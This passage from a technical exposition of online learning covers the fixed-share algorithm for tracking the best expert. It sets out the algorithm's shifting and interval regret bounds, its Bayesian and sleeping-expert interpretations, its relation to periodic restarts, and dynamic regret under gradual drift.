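Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues start from the one-round inequality that explained Hedge's delay. The loss step hasn't changed, so the inequality still holds with the intermediate weight in the numerator:

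h(t) − ℓᵢ(t) ≤ (1/η) ln(vᵢ(t)/wᵢ(t)) + η/8.

Let i(t) be the expert that the comparator follows in round t, and add up the inequalities for i(1), i(2) and so on. Under plain Hedge, the intermediate weight after one round is also the weight before the next, so the logarithms cancel as long as the comparator stays with one expert. Under fixed share they cancel only approximately. To see what is left over, pair the intermediate weight from round t − 1 with the weight at the start of round t:

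Σₜ ln(v_i(t)(t) / w_i(t)(t)) = ln(1/w_i(1)(1)) + Σₜ₌₂ ln(v_i(t−1)(t−1) / w_i(t)(t)) + ln v_i(T)(T).

The learner starts with equal weights, so the first term on the right is ln N. The last term is at most 0 because no weight exceeds 1. Each term in the middle sum corresponds to a step from one round to the next, and its size depends on whether the comparator switches at that step.

- If the comparator stays with its expert, that expert kept at least the fraction 1 − α of its weight, so the term is at most ln(1/(1 − α)).
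- If the comparator switches, its new expert has a weight of at least α/N and the old expert's weight was at most 1, so the term is at most ln(N/α).

A comparator with S segments switches S − 1 times and stays put T − S times. Therefore

shifting regret ≤ C/η + ηT/8, with C = ln N + (S − 1) ln(N/α) + (T − S) ln(1/(1 − α)).

For S = 1 and α = 0 this is Hedge's static bound. Unlike in Hedge, a switch adds at most ln(N/α)/η to the regret, however far behind the new expert had fallen.

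### Choosing the two rates

A larger α makes switches cheaper and quiet rounds more expensive. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives α = (S − 1)/(T − 1), which is the comparator's own switching frequency. Gopalan and Barman (2015), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, arrive at the same value. With it,

C = S ln N + (T − 1) H(α), where H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

H is the binary entropy, and (T − 1) H(α) is at most (S − 1) ln(e(T − 1)/(S − 1)). The best learning rate is η = √(8C/T), and the bound becomes √(TC/2), which is Hedge's static bound with C in place of ln N. This bound is of order √(S T ln(NT/S)). Lu and Zhang note in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) that no algorithm can improve this order in general.

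The exponent of T is therefore 1/2, compared with 2/3 for periodic restarts. For a million rounds with ten experts and 250 segments, the bound is about 38,000, between the 17,000 for known change times and the 98,900 for periodic restarts. With periodic restarts, a change can fall inside a block, so not knowing its time adds half a block to the bound. Fixed share has no blocks, so the bound grows by a logarithm instead.

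Both rates depend on S and T, which a learner rarely knows. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, warn that a badly chosen sharing rate adds a penalty that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Because the quiet-round term is close to αT, a rate that stays fixed while T grows adds a constant penalty per round.

Setting the sharing rate α too high raises the regret bound more than setting it too low by the same factor. With two experts, 1,000 rounds and one switch, the best rate is α = 1/999, which gives a bound of 68. If the learning rate η stays the same, a sharing rate ten times too low raises the bound to 73, because the term for the switch grows only logarithmically as α falls. A sharing rate ten times too high raises it to 93, because the term for each round without a switch grows about tenfold. Hu keeps the sharing recursion and trains a transformer,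 a kind of neural network, to set the recursion's parameters after each loss.

### The swap again

When the best expert changes from A to B after 500 rounds, setting α = 1/999 gives C ≈ 9.3, and therefore η ≈ 0.27 and a regret bound of 68.

During the first half, B's weight falls only to about 0.0021, where the weight it gains from sharing balances the weight it loses in the loss step. From round 501 on, the ratio of B's weight to A's grows by a factor of exp(η) ≈ 1.31 per round, and sharing adds a little more. B outweighs A after 21 rounds, while Hedge needed about 500.

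The guarantee is slightly weaker. An expert at the minimum weight, α/N = 1/1998, needs ln(1997)/η ≈ 28 rounds to reach a weight of one half if it is right in every round and the other expert is wrong. This number does not depend on how long the old expert was ahead. If the new expert is better by only 0.05 per round, it needs at most about 560 rounds, whereas Hedge needs 2,000 to overcome a lead of 100.

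The learner loses about 3.8 in the first half and 22 in the second, or 26 in total. Hedge loses 500.5, and Hedge restarted every 70 rounds loses 51.

About 2 of the 26 comes from the long quiet stretches, where the learner keeps 0.2% of its weight on an expert that is always wrong. Each expert gives up the same fraction of its weight in every round, even if it has just predicted perfectly. (Herbster and Warmuth's second algorithm, variable share, makes the fraction depend on the expert's loss.)

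### Averaging over every sequence of experts

The share step looks like an ad hoc correction, but it is also what a Bayesian would compute. Suppose a learner runs Hedge over all N^T sequences of experts, with starting weights that follow a prior favouring sequences with few switches. The prior draws the expert for round 1 uniformly. In each later round it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it draws a new one uniformly from all N, which may turn out to be the same expert again. A sequence with S segments then has the prior weight

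(1/N) × (α/N)^(S−1) × (1 − α + α/N)^(T−S).

For the swap there are 2^1000 sequences, or about 10^301, but the learner doesn't have to store their weights. To predict in round t, it only needs uᵢ(t), the total weight of the sequences that follow expert i in that round, for each expert i. Those sequences all incur the same loss, ℓᵢ(t), so their total weight is multiplied by exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)) when the losses arrive.

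Then the sequences branch. What a sequence does in the next round depends, under this prior, only on the expert it follows now and not on how it got there. All the sequences in group i therefore split in the same proportions, with α/N of their weight going to each expert and a further 1 − α staying with expert i. Adding up what arrives at expert j gives

uⱼ(t+1) = (α/N) Σᵢ uᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)) + (1 − α) uⱼ(t) exp(−η ℓⱼ(t)).

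Normalising these totals gives the fixed-share update, as Gopalan and Barman prove by induction over the rounds. The learner therefore needs only N weights instead of N^T, with no approximation. This particular shortcut would not work for a prior with longer memory, such as one that made a return to a previously used expert more likely, because the prior could then assign different probabilities to the next expert in two sequences that now follow the same one.

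The Bayesian interpretation also gives a shorter proof of the bound. Koolen points out in *Machine Learning Theory* that the learner with N^T weights has the same mix loss as fixed share. The telescoping argument from Hedge's proof then bounds the total mix loss by the loss of any one sequence plus (1/η) ln(1/prior weight), and Hoeffding's step adds ηT/8.

Koolen's version of the prior, like Herbster and Warmuth's original algorithm, always switches to a different expert. This changes only the meaning of the rate, since sharing α among the other N − 1 experts is the same as sharing αN/(N − 1) among all N. It makes the bound a little tighter and splits C into two parts that are easy to interpret:

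C = [ln N + (S − 1) ln(N − 1)] + (T − 1) H((S − 1)/(T − 1)).

The part in brackets comes from not knowing which expert is best in each segment, and the rest comes from not knowing when the switches happen. For the swap, the two parts are 0.7 and 7.9, and the bound falls from 68 to 66. For the million rounds with 250 segments, they are 549 and 2,315, so about four fifths of the total comes from not knowing when the switches happen.

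Fixed share needs ten weights, and with this version of the prior its bound for the million rounds is about 37,850, almost the same as for the learner that needs e^2,860 weights.

The bound holds for every sequence of losses, so changes need not happen at random with probability α. In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij (2008) call it tenuous to interpret a prior over expert sequences as a belief about a true sequence, since experts normally predict the data rather than generate it. The prior determines only which comparators the learner can follow with low regret.

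If the learner's own loss is the mix loss with η = 1, the proof doesn't need Hoeffding's step, and the shifting regret is at most C, without a factor of √T. This bound is 9.3 for two experts, 1,000 rounds and one switch. For the million-round example it is about 2,900, compared with 38,000 under general bounded losses. Herbster and Warmuth stated their original result in this form. With k switches over T rounds, the extra loss is of order k ln N + k ln(T/k). *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends fixed share to infinite sets of experts and keeps the regret of order S ln(T/S) with a sharing rate of S/T.

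### Comparators that move gradually

So far the comparator has followed one expert at a time, but it can also be a mixture that changes over time. Changing mixtures matter most for exponentiated gradient. In the earlier example with constant forecasts of 1 and −2, the mixture (2/3, 1/3) is perfect while the truth is 0. If the truth moves to −0.5, the perfect mixture becomes (1/2, 1/2).

Bousquet and Warmuth allow mixtures as comparators, but in their bound for fixed share, every shift adds ln(1/α) to C, however small the shift. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead measure how much weight moves between two mixtures p and q, using the total variation distance ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. This distance is 1/6 in the example and 1 for a complete switch from one expert to another.

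Let P be the sum of these distances over all rounds. The bound becomes

regret ≤ (1/η) [ln N + P ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − P) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8.

The proof is nearly the same. We average the one-round inequality over the experts, using the comparator's current mixture as weights, and compare that mixture with the previous round's. Each unit of weight that stays on the same expert contributes ln(1/(1 − α)), each unit that arrives at an expert contributes ln(N/α), and weight that leaves an expert contributes nothing. When the comparator follows one expert at a time, P = S − 1 and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

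With α = 1/999, the small move from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2) adds about 1.3 to C, whereas counting it as one shift would add 6.9. The difference is larger for a comparator that moves from expert A to expert B in 500 equal steps. It changes in 500 rounds, but P is only 1, so the bound over 1,000 rounds is 68, the same as for a single abrupt swap.

This bound assumes the losses are linear in the weights. For convex losses, the learner runs the same two steps on the gradients, as in exponentiated gradient. If the linearised losses lie between −M and M, rescaling them to [0,1] multiplies the bound by 2M.

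Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the tuned bound as √((T m/2) (ln N + ln(eT/m))), where m is an upper limit on 1 + P. Treating the choice of the first expert as another switch simplifies the formula but loosens the bound when there are few changes. For the swap, the bound is 89 instead of 68. The gap shrinks as S grows, because the first segment then matters less.

### A floor instead of a share

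Since the proof relies on a minimum weight, the learner could enforce one directly. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) develops this approach, replacing the share step with a projection. After the loss step, the learner moves to the closest set of weights, measured by relative entropy, in which every expert has at least α/N. To do this, it raises the low weights to α/N and scales the others down by a common factor. If no weight is below α/N, nothing changes.

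Lu and Zhang merge the two steps into one by computing Hedge's update as an optimisation over only those weights that are at or above the floor. With a floor of S/(NT), they prove a bound of ηT + S ln(NT/S)/η + S, which has the same order as the bound for fixed share but larger constants.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain better constants for the projection:

shifting regret ≤ (1/η) [ln N + (S − 1) ln(N/α)] + ηT/8 + αT.

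A switch adds the same amount to the regret bound as under fixed share, for the same reason, but the term for rounds without a switch arises differently. The learner's weights can never put everything on one expert, so the proof first compares the learner with a mixture that puts 1 − α on that expert and spreads α equally over all N. This mixture respects the floor, and since losses lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most α more per round than the expert does. The projection cannot worsen the bound against this mixture, because it never moves the weights further from a target that respects the floor.

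Each round without a switch thus adds α to the regret bound under the projection and about α/η under fixed share. At the learning rates relevant here, which are well below 1, the projection has the smaller bound, although Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the fixed-share bound slightly better. For the swap, with the same α and η, the bound is about 65 for the projection and 68 for fixed share. Retuning α to (S − 1)/(ηT) lowers the projection's bound to 63. In general, the tuned bounds differ only in that the projection has ln(ηT/(S − 1)) where fixed share has approximately ln(T/(S − 1)). For the million rounds with 250 segments, the bound is 34,600 for the projection and 38,000 for fixed share.

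Under fixed share, a bad expert receives α/N in every round and loses only about a quarter of its weight in the next loss step (at η = 0.27), so its weight settles at about four times the floor. Under the projection, its weight stays at the floor, which is 0.0005 in the swap. The learner therefore loses less in quiet rounds, but the new best expert starts from a lower weight and needs 28 rounds to take over instead of 21. With the same α and η, the projection loses about 32 on the swap and fixed share 26, although the projection has the smaller bound. On a sequence with longer quiet stretches, the projection would lose less than fixed share.

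### The bound on an interval

A shifting bound doesn't immediately imply a bound on every interval, because the regret on other intervals can be negative. György, Linder and Lugosi (2012), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, note that the proofs usually need only small changes to bound the regret on every interval, and that is true for fixed share.

Take any interval of L rounds and let i be the best expert on it. Add up the one-round inequalities for expert i over these rounds only. Expert i enters the interval with a weight of at least α/N, whatever happened before, and there are L − 1 quiet passages between its rounds. So

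interval regret ≤ (1/η) [ln(N/α) + (L − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηL/8.

With α = 1/L, the quiet-round part adds up to at most 1, and the bracket is at most ln(NL) + 1 = ln(eNL). Setting η = √(8 ln(eNL)/L) then gives

interval regret ≤ √(L ln(eNL)/2).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive this bound from their general theorem with a comparator that has total weight 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it. Entering the interval counts as one unit of movement, and leaving it counts as none. They note that the bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

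For an interval of L = 4,000 rounds and N = 10 predictors, fixed share's regret bound is about 152, compared with 400 for restarting Hedge every 252 rounds and nearly 4,000 for plain Hedge. Starting a fresh run of Hedge exactly when the interval begins would give a bound of 68. Fixed share comes within a factor of 2.3 of this without knowing when the interval begins.

The regret bound does not depend on the total number of rounds T, and the same settings keep regret to at most 152 on every interval of up to 4,000 rounds. However, they are tuned to L = 4,000. On an interval of 100 rounds, they guarantee a regret of at most about 72, while settings chosen for that length would guarantee 20. On an interval of 100,000 rounds, they guarantee about 2,140, while settings chosen for that length would guarantee 860. Restarting every 252 rounds gives worse guarantees in both cases.

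## Is restarting a special case of sharing?

Periodic restarts are fixed share with a sharing rate that is at its maximum in the first round of each block and zero in all other rounds. In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) prove more broadly that two general methods for keeping regret low on every interval produce the same weights as fixed share in every round. One method restarts Hedge, and the other uses experts who are sometimes absent.

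Their setting is mix loss with η = 1. Losses may be arbitrarily large and even infinite, as when an expert assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens. In their version of fixed share, each expert gives a fraction α(t) of its weight to the other N − 1 experts just before round t, and none of that fraction comes back to it:

wᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α(t+1)) vᵢ(t) + α(t+1) (1 − vᵢ(t)) / (N − 1),

where vᵢ(t) is again the weight after Hedge's loss step. In this section, α always has this meaning. It equals (N − 1)/N times the rate in the previous section. The largest sensible value is therefore (N − 1)/N, which makes all weights equal. Anything higher would favour the experts with the worst records.

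### A fresh copy of Hedge in every round

A learner who doesn't know when the next change will come can start a new copy of Hedge in every round, so one copy always starts at the change. Hazan and Seshadhri (2007), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization*, call this method Follow the Leading History. A second layer of Hedge treats the copies as its experts and weights them by their losses. The copy that starts in round t enters with weight 1/t, and the older copies' weights are multiplied by 1 − 1/t so that the total stays 1.

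With ten experts, the learner has 10,000 expert weights by round 1,000, plus one weight for each of its 1,000 copies. These combine into ten weights, one for each expert. Let qₛ(t) be the weight of the copy that started in round s, and let wᵢₛ(t) be the weight that this copy gives to expert i. The learner's total weight on expert i is wᵢ(t) = Σₛ qₛ(t) wᵢₛ(t).

When the losses arrive, copy s multiplies wᵢₛ(t) by exp(−ℓᵢ(t)) and divides by Dₛ = Σⱼ wⱼₛ(t) exp(−ℓⱼ(t)). The second layer multiplies qₛ(t) by exp(−mix loss of copy s), which equals Dₛ by the definition of mix loss, so Dₛ cancels in the product of the two weights. Summing this product over the copies gives wᵢ(t) exp(−ℓᵢ(t)), up to a normalising constant that is the same for every expert. Together, the old copies therefore hold exactly the weights vᵢ(t) that a single run of Hedge would produce from wᵢ(t).

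The new copy then enters with a fraction r(t+1) of the total weight, spread equally over the experts:

wᵢ(t+1) = r(t+1)/N + (1 − r(t+1)) vᵢ(t).

This is the fixed-share update with α(t) = r(t) (N − 1)/N. Hazan and Seshadhri use r(t) = 1/t, but the argument holds for any sequence of entry weights.

The cancellation requires both layers to use the same learning rate and the second layer to score each copy by its mix loss. If the second layer used each copy's weighted-average loss instead, the factor would no longer be Dₛ, and ten weights would not be enough.

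*Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) addresses different problems, such as choosing a portfolio or a route through a network, where the learner picks from a huge or continuous set of options. The learner can't store a weight for each option, so keeping a collection of copies is the practical approach. To save time, the paper's method keeps only about log T of the copies.

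### Virtual experts that wake up

The other method comes from work on experts that abstain in some rounds. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, a 1997 paper by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, gives the example of sorting news articles by topic, where an expert tied to a word predicts only when the article contains that word. An expert is awake when it predicts and asleep otherwise. The learner combines the awake experts, rescaling their weights to sum to 1, and leaves the sleeping experts' weights unchanged.

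This amounts to assigning every sleeping expert the learner's own loss. The regret against an expert then doesn't change while it sleeps, and Hedge's telescoping argument bounds the regret over its waking rounds by the negative natural log of its starting weight.

For every real expert i and round s, Adamskiy and colleagues create a virtual expert that sleeps until round s and then copies expert i. The regret against this virtual expert is the regret against expert i on an interval that begins at s.

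All the virtual experts that currently copy expert i have the same loss, so the learner needs only their combined weight Vᵢ(t). If each virtual expert that wakes in round t has the starting weight p(t), then

Vᵢ(t+1) = p(t+1) + Vᵢ(t) exp(m(t) − ℓᵢ(t)),

where m(t) is the learner's mix loss. The factor exp(m(t)) keeps the sum of these weights constant during the loss step, so in round t they add up to N (p(1) + … + p(t)). Dividing by this total gives the same fixed-share update as before, with r(t) = p(t)/(p(1) + … + p(t)). If all waking times have equal starting weights, r(t) = 1/t, which is Hazan and Seshadhri's rule.

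Freund and colleagues had used a virtual expert for every interval, with a start and an end. This also needs only N weights, but Adamskiy and colleagues point out that the extra virtual experts are redundant. The regret up to round t₂ doesn't depend on what a virtual expert does afterwards, so the expert never needs to fall asleep again. Dividing the starting weight among different end points makes the bound worse, because it then contains a term larger than 2 ln t₂, where ln t₂ is enough.

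### The exact regret on an interval

Consider the interval from round t₁ to round t₂. Adamskiy and colleagues show that fixed share's largest possible regret on it is exactly

−ln [ α(t₁)/(N − 1) × (1 − α(t₁+1)) × … × (1 − α(t₂)) ].

For intervals that start in round 1, they set α(1) = (N − 1)/N, so that the first factor is the starting weight 1/N.

If we drop Hoeffding's step from the interval proof for fixed share and let the rate vary, the proof shows that the regret can't exceed the bound. The following losses reach it.

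| | Round t₁ − 1 | Rounds t₁ to t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert on the interval | infinite | 0 |
| Every other expert | finite | infinite |

The infinite loss in round t₁ − 1 reduces the best expert's weight to zero, and the share step raises it to α(t₁)/(N − 1). The learner's loss in round t₁ is therefore −ln(α(t₁)/(N − 1)). From then on, the best expert has all the weight after each loss step. The share step before round t moves α(t) of it to the other experts, so the learner's loss in round t is −ln(1 − α(t)). Losses before round t₁ − 1 don't affect these values.

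With a constant rate, the regret is ln((N − 1)/α) + (t₂ − t₁) ln(1/(1 − α)) for an interval that starts after round 1. For an interval that starts in round 1, ln N replaces the first term. A comparator with S segments follows one expert on each of S intervals, so adding up their regrets gives

shifting regret ≤ ln N + (S − 1) ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − S) ln(1/(1 − α)).

This is Herbster and Warmuth's original bound. It follows entirely from the regret on single intervals, so Adamskiy and colleagues regard the interval bounds as more fundamental. In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, a talk on the same work, Adamskiy (2014) also joins the worst cases for consecutive segments into one sequence. This is possible because the next segment's best expert already has infinite loss at the end of the current segment. The shifting bound is therefore exact too. In an example with α = 1/999, two experts have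 losses of 0 and infinity and swap roles after 500 of 1,000 rounds. The learner loses 0.7 in round 1, 6.9 in round 501 and 0.5 over the remaining rounds of each half, or 8.6 in total.

Earlier proofs gave much looser bounds. For ten experts and the interval from round 501 to round 1,000, Hazan and Seshadhri's stated bound is 27, including the ln 10 that the copy itself may lose, while their method's exact regret is 9.1. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) gives a more recent bound for exp-concave losses, a class that includes squared error on a bounded range, with a sharing rate that falls roughly like 1/(t ln² t). For mix loss on the same interval, this bound is also about 27, while the exact value is 12.2.

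The exact formula makes it easy to compare schedules. For ten experts, the worst-case regrets are:

| Rate α(t) | Rounds 1 to 1,000 | Rounds 1 to 100,000 | Rounds 99,001 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, 1/1,000 | 3.3 | 102.4 | 10.1 |
| 1/t | 9.2 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| 1/t² | 3.0 | 3.0 | 25.2 |

The constant rate is the right size for the late, short interval and does best there, but it does by far the worst over all 100,000 rounds. With a rate of 1/t², the learner does almost as well over the whole sequence as plain Hedge, which has a regret of at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3. But the learner's regret after a late change is 25, because by then it is sharing almost nothing.

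### No algorithm does better on every interval

None of these schedules is best in all three columns, and Adamskiy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under mix loss. For any algorithm, some fixed-share schedule has worst-case regret at least as low on every interval. An algorithm with lower worst-case regret than a fixed-share schedule on one interval must have higher worst-case regret on another.

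The proof uses φ(t), the algorithm's worst-case regret on round t alone. In that round, the algorithm must give every expert a weight of at least exp(−φ(t)), whatever happened before. If some expert had less, an adversary could give that expert loss 0 and all the others infinite loss, and the regret would exceed φ(t).

Let α(t) = (N − 1) exp(−φ(t)). Any N − 1 experts together hold weight at least α(t), so the remaining expert holds at most 1 − α(t). An adversary can force a regret of φ(t₁) in the first round of the interval, then in every later round give loss 0 to the expert that was best in the first round and infinite loss to the rest. The algorithm's loss in each later round is then at least −ln(1 − α(t)). Since φ(t₁) = −ln(α(t₁)/(N − 1)), adding these lower bounds to φ(t₁) gives exactly fixed share's regret with the schedule α(t).

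Adamskiy and colleagues conclude that fixed share "simply is the optimal adaptive algorithm". This is true of the family of fixed-share algorithms, but the theorem does not determine which schedule α(t) to use. The family includes plain Hedge, with α(t) = 0 throughout, which has the lowest possible regret, ln N, on intervals that start in round 1 and infinite regret on all others.

It does rule out some attractive guarantees. A learner can guarantee regret of at most a(t₁) plus a constant on every interval starting at round t₁, however long it lasts, exactly when the sum of exp(−a(t)) over all rounds is finite. A bound of 2 ln t₁ plus a constant is therefore achievable, but ln t₁ plus a constant is not, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Accepting unlimited regret on intervals that start in the first million rounds can improve the later guarantees by at most a constant.

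The upper bounds also hold for every mixable loss if we divide them by η, the rate at which the loss is mixable. For squared error between 0 and 1 and η = 1/2, the regret is at most twice the formula. Adamskiy and colleagues leave matching lower bounds for these losses as an open problem.

For general losses in [0,1], the learner must also tune η to the length of the interval, as the fixed-share proof for bounded losses showed. Under mix loss, a single schedule can keep regret logarithmic on both short and long intervals. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) points out that fixed share's bound for weighted-average loss, of order √(T ln(NT)), is weak on short intervals.

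### Periodic restarts as a sharing schedule

Restarting Hedge every K rounds is the same as sharing with α(t) = (N − 1)/N in the first round of each block and α(t) = 0 in all other rounds. The high rate resets every weight to 1/N, and a rate of 0 leaves plain Hedge. In terms of Follow the Leading History, the new copy gets all the weight at the start of each block, and copies that start at other times get none.

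This identity involves only the weights, so it holds for every loss and every learning rate. But the virtual experts can only approximate a hard reset, because an exact one would require those that wake at the start of a block to have infinitely more starting weight than all earlier ones combined.

For an interval that begins at a restart and ends within the same block, the formula gives a regret of −ln(1/N) = ln N, which no algorithm can improve on. Every further restart inside the interval multiplies the product by 1 − (N − 1)/N = 1/N and so adds another ln N. With ten experts and blocks of K = 252 rounds, restarted Hedge has a worst-case regret of 36.8 over 16 whole blocks. Fixed share with a constant rate of 1/4,032, matched to the length of that interval, has a worst-case regret of 11.5.

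For an interval that begins in the middle of a block, the first factor is α(t₁) = 0 and the regret is infinite. This infinite regret can actually occur. If an expert has infinite loss once, Hedge gives it zero weight until the next restart. If it then becomes the only good expert, the learner's loss is infinite in the next round. A hard reset does all its sharing at the restarts and leaves the learner unprotected between them. Periodic restarts are still optimal in the sense of the theorem, because no algorithm has regret at least as low on every interval and lower on some interval.

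A tiny sharing rate between restarts removes the infinite value. With ten experts and α = 10⁻⁶ in the rounds without a restart, an interval that begins mid-block and ends before the next restart has a regret of at most 16.0. The sharing adds about 0.00025 to the regret bound for each block of 252 rounds. Hu's controller, which chooses a new sharing rate after each round, similarly keeps the rate strictly above 0 and below a maximum that is less than 1, which excludes both plain Hedge and full resets.

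With losses in [0,1], the infinite value becomes a regret of order K, as the analysis of restarts showed. Each round can change the ratio between two weights by at most a factor of exp(η), so every expert still has a weight of at least exp(−η*a*)/N when *a* rounds have passed since a restart.

Bounded losses therefore keep each predictor's weight above a minimum, but this minimum shrinks exponentially with the time since the last restart. With K = 252 and η = 0.27, it is about 10⁻¹⁶ in the middle of a block. Under fixed share, the minimum stays at α/(N − 1).

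The difference matters most for probability forecasts with the logarithmic score. Suppose ten experts always assign at least 1% to the event that happens, so their losses are at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 per round. If one expert is the worst for the first 126 rounds of a block and the best for the other 126, restarted Hedge can have a regret of about 580 on the second half, while fixed share with α = 1/252 has a regret of at most 8.2.

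### Restarting at random times

In the Bayesian interpretation of fixed share, the prior describes a sequence of experts with occasional switches. Koolen and de Rooij note that at each switch in this model, a new expert is drawn from the starting weights, regardless of the earlier experts. This suggests a simpler algorithm that runs plain Hedge and resets all the weights with a small probability in each round.

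Balcan and colleagues analyse this algorithm and show that it can have regret proportional to T after a single switch. They use it in their proof because its unnormalised weights have the same expected values as those of fixed share. But the learner acts on normalised weights, whose expected values can differ from those of fixed share. Each normalised weight is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on when the resets happened, and the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values.

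The counterexample is the swap, with one change halfway through T rounds and a reset probability of about 1/T, the tuned value for one switch. With probability greater than 1/2, no reset happens between rounds T/4 and 3T/4. The old best expert then enters the second half with a lead of at least T/4, and Hedge needs at least T/4 rounds to overcome it. Balcan and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least T/16.

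For 1,000 rounds, this lower bound gives 62.5, but the actual expected loss is about 320. If the last reset was x rounds before the change, the learner loses about x rounds' worth after the change, unless another reset comes first. With a reset probability of 1/999, the last reset is usually long before the change and the next one long after it. Fixed share loses 26 on the same data.

Fixed share does better because it averages over all possible reset times and uses the losses to reweight them. Balcan and colleagues write its total weight as a sum over every pattern of resets, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well Hedge would have done with those resets. A pattern with a reset at round 501 has a low prior probability, but soon after the change it outweighs the patterns that still put most weight on the old expert. The random algorithm draws a single pattern from the prior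 and keeps it, however badly it performs.

Randomness is harmless if the probabilities depend on the losses. Balcan and colleagues need to sample because their learner chooses from a continuous range of options and can't store a weight for each one. In round t, they draw one of the copies of Hedge started in rounds 1 to t, then draw an option from that copy's weights. Each copy's probability depends on its past performance, as in Follow the Leading History, so the chosen option has exactly the same distribution as in fixed share.

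## What happens when the environment drifts gradually?

The shifting bounds for restarts and for fixed share both grow with the number of switches, which is a poor measure of gradual change. Suppose a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a million rounds, and each of 1,001 experts always forecasts a different value from 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1. Under squared error, the best expert changes 1,000 times. The switch-counting bound for restarted Hedge is about 227,000, and a finer grid of experts would make it larger. But each switch leads to a neighbour whose loss is almost the same, so a comparator that skipped most of them would do nearly as well.

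Besbes and colleagues instead measure how far the losses themselves move. Let μᵢ(t) be expert i's expected loss in round t. The variation of a sequence is

Σₜ₌₂ maxᵢ |μᵢ(t) − μᵢ(t−1)|,

and the variation budget V is an upper limit on this sum. (Their definition takes the largest change over a whole set of possible decisions. For mixtures of experts under weighted-average loss, the largest change always occurs at a single expert.) In the example V is about 1.5, however fine the grid. When two experts with losses 0 and 1 exchange roles, V is 1.

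The definition uses expected losses because noise in the realised losses would otherwise hide the drift. Two experts whose losses are independent fair coin flips have V = 0, although at least one of their realised losses changes in about three quarters of the rounds. Dynamic regret in this section also compares expected losses, so it is 0 for every learner in the coin example. It was about 250 when computed with realised losses.

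V also counts changes that all experts share, although these affect neither the regret nor Hedge's weights. A forecaster can therefore subtract any common amount from all the losses of a round before computing V.

### From static to dynamic regret

As in the swap, a learner who matches the best fixed decision can still fall far behind a moving one. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, the decision is a number x between −1 and 2, and the loss is x² in the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x in the second. The best moving choice is x = 0 and then x = 1, for a total loss of −T/2. The best fixed choice, x = 1/2, has a total of −T/4 and so trails by T/4. (The example's stated budget of V = 1 is too small. The two functions differ by 2x, which reaches 4 at x = 2, but a budget of 4 is still independent of T.)

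With restarts, a single expert needs to serve for only K rounds. The dynamic regret in a block is the sum of two parts:

- the learner's loss minus the loss of the block's best single expert, which is the static regret over K rounds
- that expert's loss minus the loss of the best expert in each round, which depends only on the environment.

To bound the second part, let Vⱼ be the variation within block j, and let i be the best expert in the block's first round. By any later round of the block, expert i's expected loss has risen by at most Vⱼ. The expert that is best in that later round started no lower than i and has fallen by at most Vⱼ. Expert i is therefore never more than 2Vⱼ worse than the best expert, which adds up to at most 2KVⱼ over the block. The block's best single expert does at least as well as i. Summing over all blocks gives

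dynamic regret ≤ (number of blocks) × (static regret over K rounds) + 2KV.

Choosing the expert that is best in the block's middle round would halve the last term, because drift in each half of the block would then affect only the rounds in that half.

Besbes and colleagues prove this for any algorithm with a static guarantee. When static regret is of order √K, the two terms balance when K is of order (T/V)^(2/3), and the dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

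Hedge's static bound carries over to expected losses if the noise is independent from round to round. The weights in round t depend only on earlier rounds, so the noise in round t does not bias the learner's loss. The expert that happens to do best in a block also has an expected total no higher than that of any expert chosen in advance. Restarted Hedge therefore satisfies

dynamic regret ≤ T √(ln N / (2K)) + 2KV.

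The sum is smallest at K = (T² ln N / (32V²))^(1/3), where it equals about 1.89 (V T² ln N)^(1/3). This is the S-segment bound with 4V in place of S − 1. In the example with 1,001 experts, the best K is about 4,600 and the bound is 41,200, while the bound from counting switches is 227,000. With ten experts and V = 10, the best K is about 900 and the bound is 53,800. Multiplying V by eight doubles the bound and divides the best K by four.

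A smaller static regret leads to a better rate. For squared error with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, Hedge with η = 1/2 has a static regret of at most 2 ln N for any block length. The best restart period is then √(T ln N / V), and the bound is 4√(T V ln N), or 12,900 in the example with 1,001 experts. Besbes and colleagues find the same order, √(VT) up to a logarithm, for losses whose curvature stays above a positive constant, if the learner observes noisy slopes. They also prove that no learner can improve on √(VT) in that setting.

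The restart period depends on V, which the learner has to estimate. Besbes and colleagues show that the regret bound worsens gradually as the estimate becomes less accurate. If the learner assumes a constant V when it is really of order T^(1/4), the regret is of order T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) for a correct estimate.

### Why noise makes the rate unavoidable

When the number of switches is counted, periodic restarts give regret with an exponent of 2/3 on T, and fixed share improves it to 1/2. But when the environment has a variation budget V and the feedback is noisy, Besbes and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of order at least V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

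In their proof, an adversary divides the rounds into blocks of D rounds and tosses a coin at the start of each block to choose between two nearly flat functions. One has its minimum near 1/4 and the other near 3/4, and they differ by at most 2δ at any point. There are T/D blocks, so setting δ = VD/(2T) keeps the total variation within V.

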